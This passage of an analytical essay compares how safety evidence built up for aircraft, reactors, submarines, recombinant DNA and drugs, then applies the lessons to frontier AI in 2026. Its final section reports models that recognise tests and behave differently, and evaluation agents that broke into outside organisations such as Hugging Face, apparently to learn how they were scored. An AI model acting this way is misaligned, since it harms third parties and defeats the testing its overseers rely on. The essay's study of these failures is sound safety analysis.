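| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and navigation computers | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that limit what the pilot can make the aircraft do | 0.04 | 2025 |

Design changes can introduce danger, but they can also make aircraft safer, because designers use new types to correct the weaknesses of old ones. The newest generation has the lowest accident rate. Generation 3 brought better navigation displays and terrain warnings, and Airbus reports that its rate of flying into the ground under control was 87% lower than generation 2's. Generation 4 added computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and angle, and its rate of loss-of-control accidents was 91% lower than generation 3's.

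But new technology also brought new kinds of accident. The first generation 4 aircraft, the Airbus A320, entered service in 1988, and three had crashed by January 1992. In the third crash, near Strasbourg, the pilots probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had set the autopilot to descend at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the intended rate. Experience with older cockpits could not have revealed this mistake. The crash killed 87 people, and Airbus later changed the display to make the two settings easier to tell apart.

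The A320's history suggests a narrower version of Downer's claim. A new design may become safer than the old one after years of corrections, but when it enters service, people know less about its safety than about the old one's.

The generation 1 rate comes from flights more than 40 years before those in the generation 4 rate, so better training and air traffic control could explain much of the difference. Comparing generations 3 and 4 over the same ten years is fairer. Airbus has an interest in that comparison, because its own aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025. It counts the Boeing 737 MAX as generation 3. It also leaves out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, a generation 4 aircraft, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Generation 4 would still have a clearly lower rate than generation 3 if Airbus had included that crash and moved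 the two MAX crashes into generation 4.

### Concorde and composite aircraft

The supersonic airliner Concorde had a small fleet and no closely related designs. According to *Concorde History*, only 14 entered service, seven with each of two airlines. *Concorde, Fifteen Years on the Front Line* judged them reliable, but described the problems of maintaining a "radically different aircraft that operates in a radically different environment".

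On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed after take-off from Paris, killing 113 people. The fleet had made roughly 90,000 flights without a fatal accident. By the rule of three, that record was still consistent with a risk as high as 1 in 30,000 flights, or 33 per million, 30 times the generation 2 rate. After the crash, the measured rate was about 11 per million flights, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 62. One crash changed Concorde's safety record from one of the best in aviation to one of the worst, but neither record was strong evidence of its true risk.

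Concorde's small fleet had still produced warnings before the crash. In the crash, a strip of metal on the runway cut a tyre, and a piece of rubber hit the wing and ruptured a fuel tank. French investigators counted 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated Concorde tyres, six of which had led to punctured tanks. More flights would have given a better estimate of the accident rate, but these cases had already shown that a burst tyre could puncture a tank. The airlines fitted stronger tyres and tank linings only after the crash.

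The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, is about half carbon-fibre composite by weight. *Composite Structures, Design, Safety and Innovation* attributes the safety of aluminium aircraft to lessons learned by trial and error in service, and warns that very few of them carry over to composites. A knock can separate the layers inside a composite panel while leaving hardly any dent, so inspectors who know how to find cracks in metal could miss the damage. Manufacturers prepared by first using composites in smaller structures, including the tail of the Boeing 777.

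The 787 has not had a fatal structural failure, and its 2025 crash followed a loss of engine thrust. Its most serious early problem came from another new feature, its lithium-ion batteries. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within ten days, after the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. Regulators grounded every 787 until Boeing redesigned the battery installation.

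### The 737 MAX

Boeing presented the 737 MAX as another version of an aircraft that airlines had flown since 1968. The FAA certified it in 2017 as an amendment to the existing 737 certificate. The MAX had larger engines, and because the old airframe sat low to the ground, Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

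MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing first designed it for high-speed flight, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The company assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds, and left MCAS out of their manuals.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air MAX, which crashed into the sea off Indonesia with 189 people on board. The FAA calculated that without a correction the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. The MAX had made roughly 500,000 flights by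 then, so its rate was about four fatal crashes per million flights, nearly 30 times the recent generation 3 rate.

Decades of safe 737 flights were good evidence about the parts Boeing had kept, but almost none about MCAS, which earlier 737s did not have. Downer notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a "light modification", but can never define that term perfectly. Boeing also had a strong financial reason to keep the differences small on paper, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for its pilots.

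The MAX is weaker evidence for Downer's claim about the limits of tests, because an ordinary analysis of a sensor failure could have exposed the danger. He attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings. He also points to the door plug (a panel filling an unused exit) that came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, apparently because bolts were missing. In his view, Boeing had become less willing to make the costly choices behind its safety record. If so, an unchanged design can also become less safe when its manufacturer's practices change.

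### Reactors that outgrew their record

American reactor manufacturers increased the size of their plants much faster than they gained experience. In 1963 a New Jersey power company ordered Oyster Creek, a reactor with an electrical output of 515 megawatts. Even in the late 1960s, operating experience came only from units of about 200 megawatts or less. According to the NRC, by the time Oyster Creek began operating in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

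Engineers called this "design by extrapolation". They had used it for coal-fired plants since the early 1950s, and it seemed to work until the mid-1960s. One power company executive said he had hoped his huge new coal units would run like the old ones, but "they sure as hell don't". Larger reactors could also fail in a new way, because a melted core might breach a containment that would have held in a small plant.

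The AEC's reviewers could not keep up with their caseload. Between 1965 and 1970, their number grew by about 50% while their licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%, so each had nearly five times as much work. The average review of a construction permit application lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months. Builders also customised plants that nominally shared a design, so reviewers could not simply apply their findings from one plant to the next. The AEC and its successor often ordered changes after construction had started, and one reactor had received 64 of these changes by 1976.

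Reactor designs became more standardised from about 1975. After 1978, no company started building a new American power reactor until 2013. Regulators issued most of their guides for reactor designers between 1970 and 1978, and the number of guides then stayed almost constant for 20 years. Existing plants also became more dependable, producing less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002.

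This improvement is consistent with Downer's argument, but operator training improved and risk assessment increased in the same period, after Three Mile Island. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a plant can run without interruption despite a serious weakness that no one has noticed.

### The costs of standard designs

Suppose 50 reactors share a fault that causes an accident once in every 100 reactor-years. On average, the first accident will happen after two years, and operators can then correct the fault in all 50. If each reactor instead has a different fault that causes accidents at the same rate, the lessons from one accident do little to protect the other plants. About 16 of the 50 would have an accident within 40 years.

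This advantage is smaller if a shared fault develops everywhere before anyone finds it. France has 56 reactors in a few standard series. In late 2021 the utility EDF found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at its Civaux plant, then looked for them elsewhere. By the spring of 2022 it had shut down 12 reactors because of known or suspected cracks, and that year its nuclear output fell to the lowest level in more than 30 years. Inspectors found the cracks before they caused an accident, but France lost much of its electricity supply during an energy crisis.

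The French cracks also partly support Downer's argument. They were most common in the newer series, for which French designers had changed the pipe layout. The oldest series, which was closest to the original American design, had few cracks.

Stable designs can also preserve old weaknesses. Boeing needed MCAS partly because it kept an airframe from the 1960s that had little room under the wings. It also kept an older warning system so that pilots could switch between versions of the 737 with little retraining. That system lacked the central display that ranks alerts on most newer airliners. A completely new aircraft could have avoided both problems, but would have introduced unknown ones.

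### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture with a notable part of the fall in accidents. One way to isolate the effect of design is to compare old and new types that the same airlines fly on similar routes in the same years. The rates for generations 3 and 4 cover the same years but not the same airlines, and older aircraft often pass to cargo carriers or to airlines with less money for maintenance and training.

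Researchers could also follow one aircraft type for decades. If its accident rate falls while its design hardly changes, the improvement probably came mostly from pilots, mechanics and regulators. They could also compare kinds of accident. Software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits should reduce losses of control more than runway accidents, and Airbus reports a larger reduction for loss of control (91%) than for running off the runway (60%). Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* calls the 257 million generation 4 flights made by the end of 2023 a strong statistical basis for crediting this technology. So many flights reduce the effect of chance, but they do not remove the differences between airlines.

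Researchers could test Downer's claim by ranking new aircraft types by how much their designers changed, then comparing groundings and urgent repair orders in their first five years of service. Fatal crashes are too rare for this comparison. If he is right, the most heavily changed types should have the most groundings and repair orders under the same regulator. The A320 and the 787 fit this prediction. The MAX fits only if researchers measure a change by the failures it can cause, rather than by how much of the aircraft is new.

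### When experience transfers

The risk of a new version has two parts:

risk of new version = risk from failures it shares with the old version + risk from new failures

The old version's record limits only the risk from failures that both versions share. Suppose the old version made 100 million flights without a certain kind of accident, and the new version has made 100,000 without one. The old record limits the risk from shared failures to about 1 in 33 million flights. But if the change could have introduced a new cause of that accident, the new version's own record limits the risk from that cause to only about 1 in 33,000. The limit on the total risk is then almost the same as if the old version had never flown.

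For past experience to count, the new version must also face similar conditions. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, which had flown successfully dozens of times. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the software produced a number too large for the computer to handle, and the main and backup computers both shut down. The Therac-25 had a similar problem because AECL reused software without the protective circuits that had made its faults harmless.

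Experience with an old version of a technology is evidence about a new one only to the extent that engineers can show that both can fail in the same ways and are used in the same conditions. To do this, they can list every change, trace the failures each could cause, and test for those failures. Someone who gains nothing from calling the changes small should check the work.

Even a little doubt about a design change can matter. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a change to an airliner introduces no new way to crash, but thinks that if it does, the aircraft could crash once in 100,000 flights. The 1% doubt adds a risk of one crash in 10 million flights, more than twice the current fatal accident rate of generation 4 aircraft.

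## Whether accidents had to come first

Engineers gained much of their operating experience from disasters, but the dates only partly support the inference that strong safety evidence can come only after an accident.

### Seven technologies compared

Numbers in brackets are years since first use. The quantitative assurance column gives the first risk estimate, test result or exposure limit supported by reasonable data.

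| Technology | First use | First recognised serious harm | First binding standard | First quantitative assurance | What forced the standard and the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical X-rays | 1896 | 1896 (0) | 1934 (38), advisory only | 1925 (29) | Burns and cancers among operators |
| Radium dial paint | 1917 | 1925 (8) | 1941 (24), advisory only | 1941 (24) | Martland's evidence, then wartime demand for dials |
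| Jet airliners | 1952 | 1954 (2) | 1956 (4) | 1956 (4) | Two Comet crashes |
| US power reactors | 1957 | 1979 (22) | 1954 (3 years before) | 1975 (18) | Standard: the law that let private companies in. Number: a senator's request |
| Deepwater wells in the US Gulf | 1978 | 2010 (32) | 2003 (25) | 2002 (24) | The regulator's doubts about shear rams |
| Space Shuttle | 1981 | 1986 (5) | Before first flight | 1988 (7) | Standard: NASA's own policy. Number: the Challenger accident |
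| Therac-25 | 1982 | 1986 (4) | 1996 (14) | None | Injuries from medical devices |

The median lag between first use and recognised harm is five years. Harm came before the first standard in four of the seven cases. Standards came first for reactors, deepwater wells and the Shuttle, but they did not prevent the accidents, and the authorities tightened them afterwards.

Many of these dates depend on judgement. The lag for X-rays is eight years if serious harm means a death. The lag for reactors is nine years if the Fermi plant's partial melt counts as serious harm, and the lag for deepwater wells is one year if Ixtoc is included, although that well was in shallow water. The median lag is still five years with all three changes. The order of events is more sensitive to these choices. Britain already had a general rule against fatigue failures in 1948, and if that counts as the first standard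 for jets, harm came before the first standard in only three cases.

### Other pressures for evidence

Research sometimes led to stricter rules without an accident. Researchers discovered in 1966 that a melted core could breach containment, 13 years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Cooling tests in 1970 led to tighter requirements in 1973.

But regulators often did little with research until an accident made it urgent. The NRC made little use of the Reactor Safety Study's method before Three Mile Island, and the offshore regulator approved Macondo's permit without asking for the shear-ram evidence it required. In both cases researchers had already identified the danger, and the accident mainly gave officials a reason to act.

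Outsiders such as Harrison Martland and the hospital physicist Fritz Hager forced companies to face evidence they had dismissed, but only after people had started dying. Courts did less. The Supreme Court let construction of the Fermi reactor continue, the dial painters' employer settled without admitting liability, and AECL changed nothing when the first injured patient sued.

Private insurers' reluctance to cover reactors led to the Brookhaven estimates, but Congress then provided government coverage, which removed some of the financial pressure to improve those estimates. Professional bodies set the first radiation limits decades before most governments did, but the American Medical Association approved radium for internal use until 1932.

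### Accidents that changed too little

People often fixed the part that had failed but not the wider problem. AECL redesigned a switch after the Hamilton overdose, though it never showed that the switch was at fault. Manufacturers built stronger shear rams after Ixtoc but had no device ready to cap a deepwater well. In *Reflections on safety*, a former spacecraft test engineer points out that NASA redesigned the Shuttle's boosters after Challenger, but its safety culture remained flawed, and the agency lost Columbia 17 years later.

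Tests had found substandard pipe joints in the US Navy submarine Thresher before it sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board. The *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress, explains that the submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last overhaul, a shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel, and found 14% substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 joints would have been defective.

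The Navy never established the exact cause. It believes that a joint burst and flooded the engine room, that salt water short-circuited equipment and shut down the reactor, and that ice blocked the air pipes needed to empty the ballast tanks. Without waiting for proof, it restricted the depth of all its submarines and within two months created a programme called SUBSAFE, which covers everything needed to keep water out and to bring a flooding submarine back to the surface.

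SUBSAFE certifies a submarine only if records show that its design, materials, construction and tests meet the requirements. Auditors check the records and a sample of the equipment. The officials who set technical requirements are separate from those responsible for cost and schedule, and a third office runs the audits.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003. It lost only one, Scorpion, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. *Reflections on safety* blames the loss on the lack of certification, while Sullivan testified that SUBSAFE would not have prevented it. The Naval Sea Systems Command says Scorpion sank for unknown reasons, which leaves both claims in doubt.

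The comparison also makes SUBSAFE look more effective than it was, because the earlier period includes two world wars and much more primitive submarines. But other evidence suggests that the programme could correct itself. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who treated requirements as goals. The Challenger accident made these reviews more urgent, so the Navy learned from NASA's disaster without losing another submarine.

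### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Biologists were more cautious with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned an experiment involving genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the work because he could not be certain it was safe.

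In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists to suspend two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria new types of drug resistance and joining animal virus genes to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can copy. Nobody had been harmed. Many scientists objected to the moratorium, but all of them observed it.

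About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, with lawyers and journalists present. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most work resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. Scientists would start with the strictest protection and revise it as they learned more. The statement also recommended deferring some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous organisms and those using more than 10 litres of culture to make harmful products.

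The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines combined four levels of laboratory containment with three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers could reduce the danger without first knowing how large it was, because they had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

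NIH then loosened the rules in steps, which Johnson (1982) describes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. It revised them in December 1978. In 1980 it lowered containment for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used, and in 1981 it exempted research with that strain. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* adds that the 1978 revision suggested shifting the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. Some critics thought the early risk studies were too ambiguous to justify the exemption.

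The critics' fears have not come true. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. This could mean that containment worked or that the experiments posed little danger. The second explanation is more likely because most of the experiments took place under relaxed rules.

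Waiting was unusually easy for recombinant DNA research. The moratorium lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. No one had products to sell yet, and NIH could withhold money from scientists who broke its rules. Researchers could also collect evidence inside sealed laboratories. Paul Berg doubted that the same process would work for disputes involving commercial interests or deep ethical disagreement.

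### The drug law of 1962

American drug companies must now show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. Under the previous law, passed in 1938, they had to submit evidence of safety but could start selling if the FDA did not object before a deadline. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959, mainly about high prices and misleading advertising.

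His proposals gained support because of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* attributes more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide to the drug. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it because the safety data were inadequate. But about 20,000 American patients received it in loosely regulated trials, and the FDA links it to 17 infants born with deformities in the United States.

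Congress passed the new law unanimously in October 1962. It required FDA approval before sale, proof of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, informed consent from trial subjects and reports of serious side effects. Much of this came from Kefauver's earlier concerns, but the thalidomide disaster got the law passed. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so proof of effectiveness alone would not have stopped it. The Cato Institute (2024) cites two drug researchers who thought even the new law would not have kept it off the American market.

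Drug companies can meet such requirements because they can test a drug on a limited number of people. If 3,000 patients in a trial suffer no serious harm, the rule of three puts the risk below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Rarer side effects may still go undetected until the drug is on sale, so the law also required companies to report them.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting can also cause deaths. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 people a year but has a 10% chance of a hidden defect that would kill 10,000, and a two-year trial would certainly reveal the defect. If the drug is safe, the delay leads to 2,000 deaths, so waiting causes 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800 expected deaths. It prevents 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths, so it does more harm than good. If the chance of a defect is 20%, waiting causes 1,600 expected deaths and prevents 2,000, so it is the better choice. For a new technology,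 nobody knows this probability with much confidence.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure what the 1962 law had cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. His model, based on the years before the law, predicted about 41 a year without it, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

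The size of the drop is hard to dismiss, and introductions also fell relative to Britain's. But Peltzman fitted his model to only 15 years of data, and thalidomide could have made companies and doctors more cautious without a new law. He also reserved drug safety for a longer study, yet *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites the article as showing that the law brought no measurable improvement in safety. The FDA replies that companies withdrew or relabelled thousands of drug products after 1962 because the evidence did not support them.

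Regulators can also reduce the delay without dropping the requirement. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* found that 95% of new cancer treatments between 2010 and 2019 gained approval in the United States before Europe. The FDA took half as long to review them, though three of its approvals were later withdrawn, compared with one in Europe. That trade-off may suit people with terminal cancer, who have little time to wait, but it would not suit healthy pregnant women taking a sedative.

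Critics of nuclear regulation argue that it raised costs without a matching gain in safety. The AEC ordered changes to reactors during construction without knowing how much each would reduce the risk. Utilities were unsure which equipment the agency's quality rules covered, so they applied them to entire systems at great expense. If the higher costs led power companies to burn more coal, the air pollution may have killed people. David Okrent of the AEC's advisory committee held that pursuing safety without regard to cost-effectiveness kills people.

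Much of that expense, however, came from seeking evidence too late. Regulators often discovered problems in large, customised reactors after the concrete had set. Earlier tests and more standard designs would probably have reduced the risk and the cost. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also discouraged orders in the 1970s. Without reliable measurements of how much each change improved safety, neither side can show whether the rules as a whole were worth their cost.

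### Which cases become history

Historians and investigators write more about disasters than about technologies that caused none. If 80 out of 100 hazardous technologies acquired good safety standards without an accident, and 20 only after one, someone who studied only famous accidents would draw every case from the 20 and conclude that accidents always come first. Recombinant DNA caused no disaster but is still famous because of its moratorium.

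Well-known cases can also make recovery look easier than it is. Jet airliners, reactors and the Shuttle all returned to service after disasters, so engineers could apply what they had learned. Passenger airships practically disappeared after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, and few people now study how their safety might have improved. In the surviving industries, the damage was limited enough for investigators to collect evidence and for others to continue the work, but the damage from a future accident might not be.

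The record of warnings has a similar bias, because investigators search the files after an accident and usually find that somebody predicted it, but few people search for predictions of accidents that never happened. Researchers could test the role of accidents more fairly by listing every hazardous technology introduced in a given period, before they know which ones failed, and following all of them.

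## Safety evidence for frontier AI in 2026

Frontier AI would belong among these technologies, because nobody knows yet whether it will cause a disaster. Very many people use it, and researchers have tested it, run a controlled experiment, calculated risks and investigated incidents. They have done much less to establish which hazards the systems must withstand.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) compares AI with aircraft. Aircraft engineers describe a system's job and surroundings, look for hazards, set safety requirements and then verify that the finished system meets them. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because of a mistake in verification. The crashes came from requirements that overlooked a hazard, as with the 737 MAX. The developer of a general-purpose AI model struggles with the early steps because it doesn't know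 where customers will use the model. Verification is also difficult because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works.

### What evaluations measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it could break into a computer network, while a behaviour evaluation measures what it does when it has the opportunity. If a model is incapable of something dangerous, its tendencies hardly matter, but once it is capable, the case for its safety depends on its behaviour and the safeguards around it.

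The best-known capability measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve of this kind:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

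Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again, but a system that must not fail needs a much higher one. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long. The curve through those two points would put its 99% horizon at about five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

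In May 2026 METR warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or more. When a model solves many of the hardest tasks, too few failures remain to show where its limit lies. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The figures for how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. METR (2026) calculated that correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

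METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would catch up with a test suite of tasks ten times as long in about a year, and timing one person on a single 400-hour task from that suite would take ten working weeks.

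### Whether the tests represent real use

METR's original tasks differ from most work in several ways, which Witkin's *Against the METR graph* takes from METR's own list. A computer can score the answers, no other people or AI agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, and few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes. The last difference matters most for safety, because a wrong action in a real company can be irreversible.

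Results also vary greatly with the type of work. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research than benchmarks suggest.

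These findings suggest that tests often overstate how useful a model is. Overestimating a dangerous ability errs on the side of caution. But a test can also make a model look safer than it is, particularly if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

De Havilland could have made its fatigue test of the Comet more representative by using a fresh specimen, but using a fresh copy of an AI model may not help, because the copy can detect the same signs that it is being tested.

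Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 100 real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers will see harm in an average of one test in 2,000. If they run 1,000 tests, they have about a 61% chance of seeing none. The rule of three would then put the rate below 1 in 333, which is less than a third of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the rate of harm in tests, but not of the rate in real tasks.

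*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports that experts at a workshop raised this problem, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Training can make it worse. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. A model caught deceiving its testers has failed evidently. If developers then train it to pass that test, it may become honest or better at deceiving them, and its score would improve either way.

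Tests drawn from real use are harder for a model to recognise as tests. In July 2026 OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had previously misbehaved and found that new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, though OpenAI itself judged the missed cases minor. Replaying real situations makes test conditions more realistic, as in the Farnborough tank test, but it covers only kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already noticed.

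### The laboratory-novice trial

A capability test can show that a model answers biology questions well, but not that a beginner could use the answers in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could do so, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that modelled parts of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

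Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no benefit from AI, but AI could still have more than doubled a novice's chance of success.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial with a 6.6% success rate in the comparison group would need roughly 500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

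Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps monitored. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose an analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups, however, named YouTube as their most useful resource.

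This trial is the strongest public evidence on whether AI helps novices with hands-on biology, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group started out more able. But it covers only mid-2025 models, beginners, and separate tasks in a laboratory that participants did not have to equip. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. The trial will also become harder to repeat. They had to block AI summaries in search engines for the comparison group, and Jackson and colleagues expect it to become increasingly difficult to measure what people can do without AI.

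### Risk calculations without failure rates

Engineers can count how often a reactor's pumps fail to start. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Retraining can also change how the network makes decisions.

One version of probabilistic risk assessment for frontier AI starts with a model's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and with the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths from these to possible harms. They put the likelihood and severity of each harm into broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their assumptions. The bands avoid false precision, but assessors still have to choose them by judgement.

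*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a more numerical method. Analysts estimate how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely each stage of an attack is to succeed and how much damage follows. Experts then use a model's benchmark scores to estimate how much AI would change each figure. A Bayesian network combines the estimates. It is a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that influence it.

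If 100 groups each attack twice a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the first three figures to 120 groups, three attacks a year and a 10% success rate, the expected loss is $36 million a year. If the true value of each of those three new figures is 1.5 times the experts' estimate, the true expected loss is about 3.4 times the estimated one.

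Independent errors would partly cancel out, but experts who rely on the same misleading benchmark may all err in the same direction. Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, usually without good reason. Checking that assumption gets harder as a risk model uses more inputs, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

The evidence behind these calculations is more like the AEC's 1957 poll of experts than the pump records used in a modern reactor assessment. The calculations may still help to rank safeguards, for instance by showing which stage of an attack most limits the damage, but they can't yet support a claim that the risk is below a stated level. MIRI's author knew of no major developer that had published an estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

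### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published investigations in August. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. This makes it harder to assume that models will ignore being tested.

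At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

These reports show that frontier models can break into real organisations when their developers did not intend it, and that a safety test can itself cause harm if the barriers around it fail. Both companies published their findings within months, whereas AECL told hospitals it knew of no other injuries. But Anthropic's disclosure came more than three months after the earliest breach it covered, so a period without reported incidents may only mean that nobody has checked for them.

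The reports cannot show how often such incidents happen without a count of comparable tests. The count of agents is also misleading, because the agents exchanged messages and came from the same developer, which makes the intrusion closer to one event than to 700. The 700 attackers would put the chance of joining between about 56% and 61% only if all 1,200 agents had been independent.

Jackson and colleagues note that reports in public incident databases often lack detail about what the AI did, and that investigators struggle to separate its contribution from its users'. Criminals who used AI successfully would also have little reason to report it.

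### A billion users

More than a billion people now use frontier AI each week. If each has ten conversations a week, the total is ten billion. Suppose a certain harm, such as dangerous medical advice, occurs independently across conversations, and users report 1% of cases. By the rule of three, a week with no reports would put the rate below about 1 in 33 million conversations. Few technologies have such a large record. But a rate just under that limit would still mean about 300 cases a week.

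The calculation works only if people recognise the harm and someone collects the reports. If long use of AI gradually weakened people's judgement, few would connect the effect to any one conversation, just as radium patients seemed healthy for years.

Ordinary conversations also provide little evidence about failures that affect all users at once. Millions of people use the same model, so a defective update could reach them all. The number of trials for such a failure is closer to the number of model versions than to the number of conversations. Twenty versions without one would be compatible with a 14% risk of such a failure in the next version.

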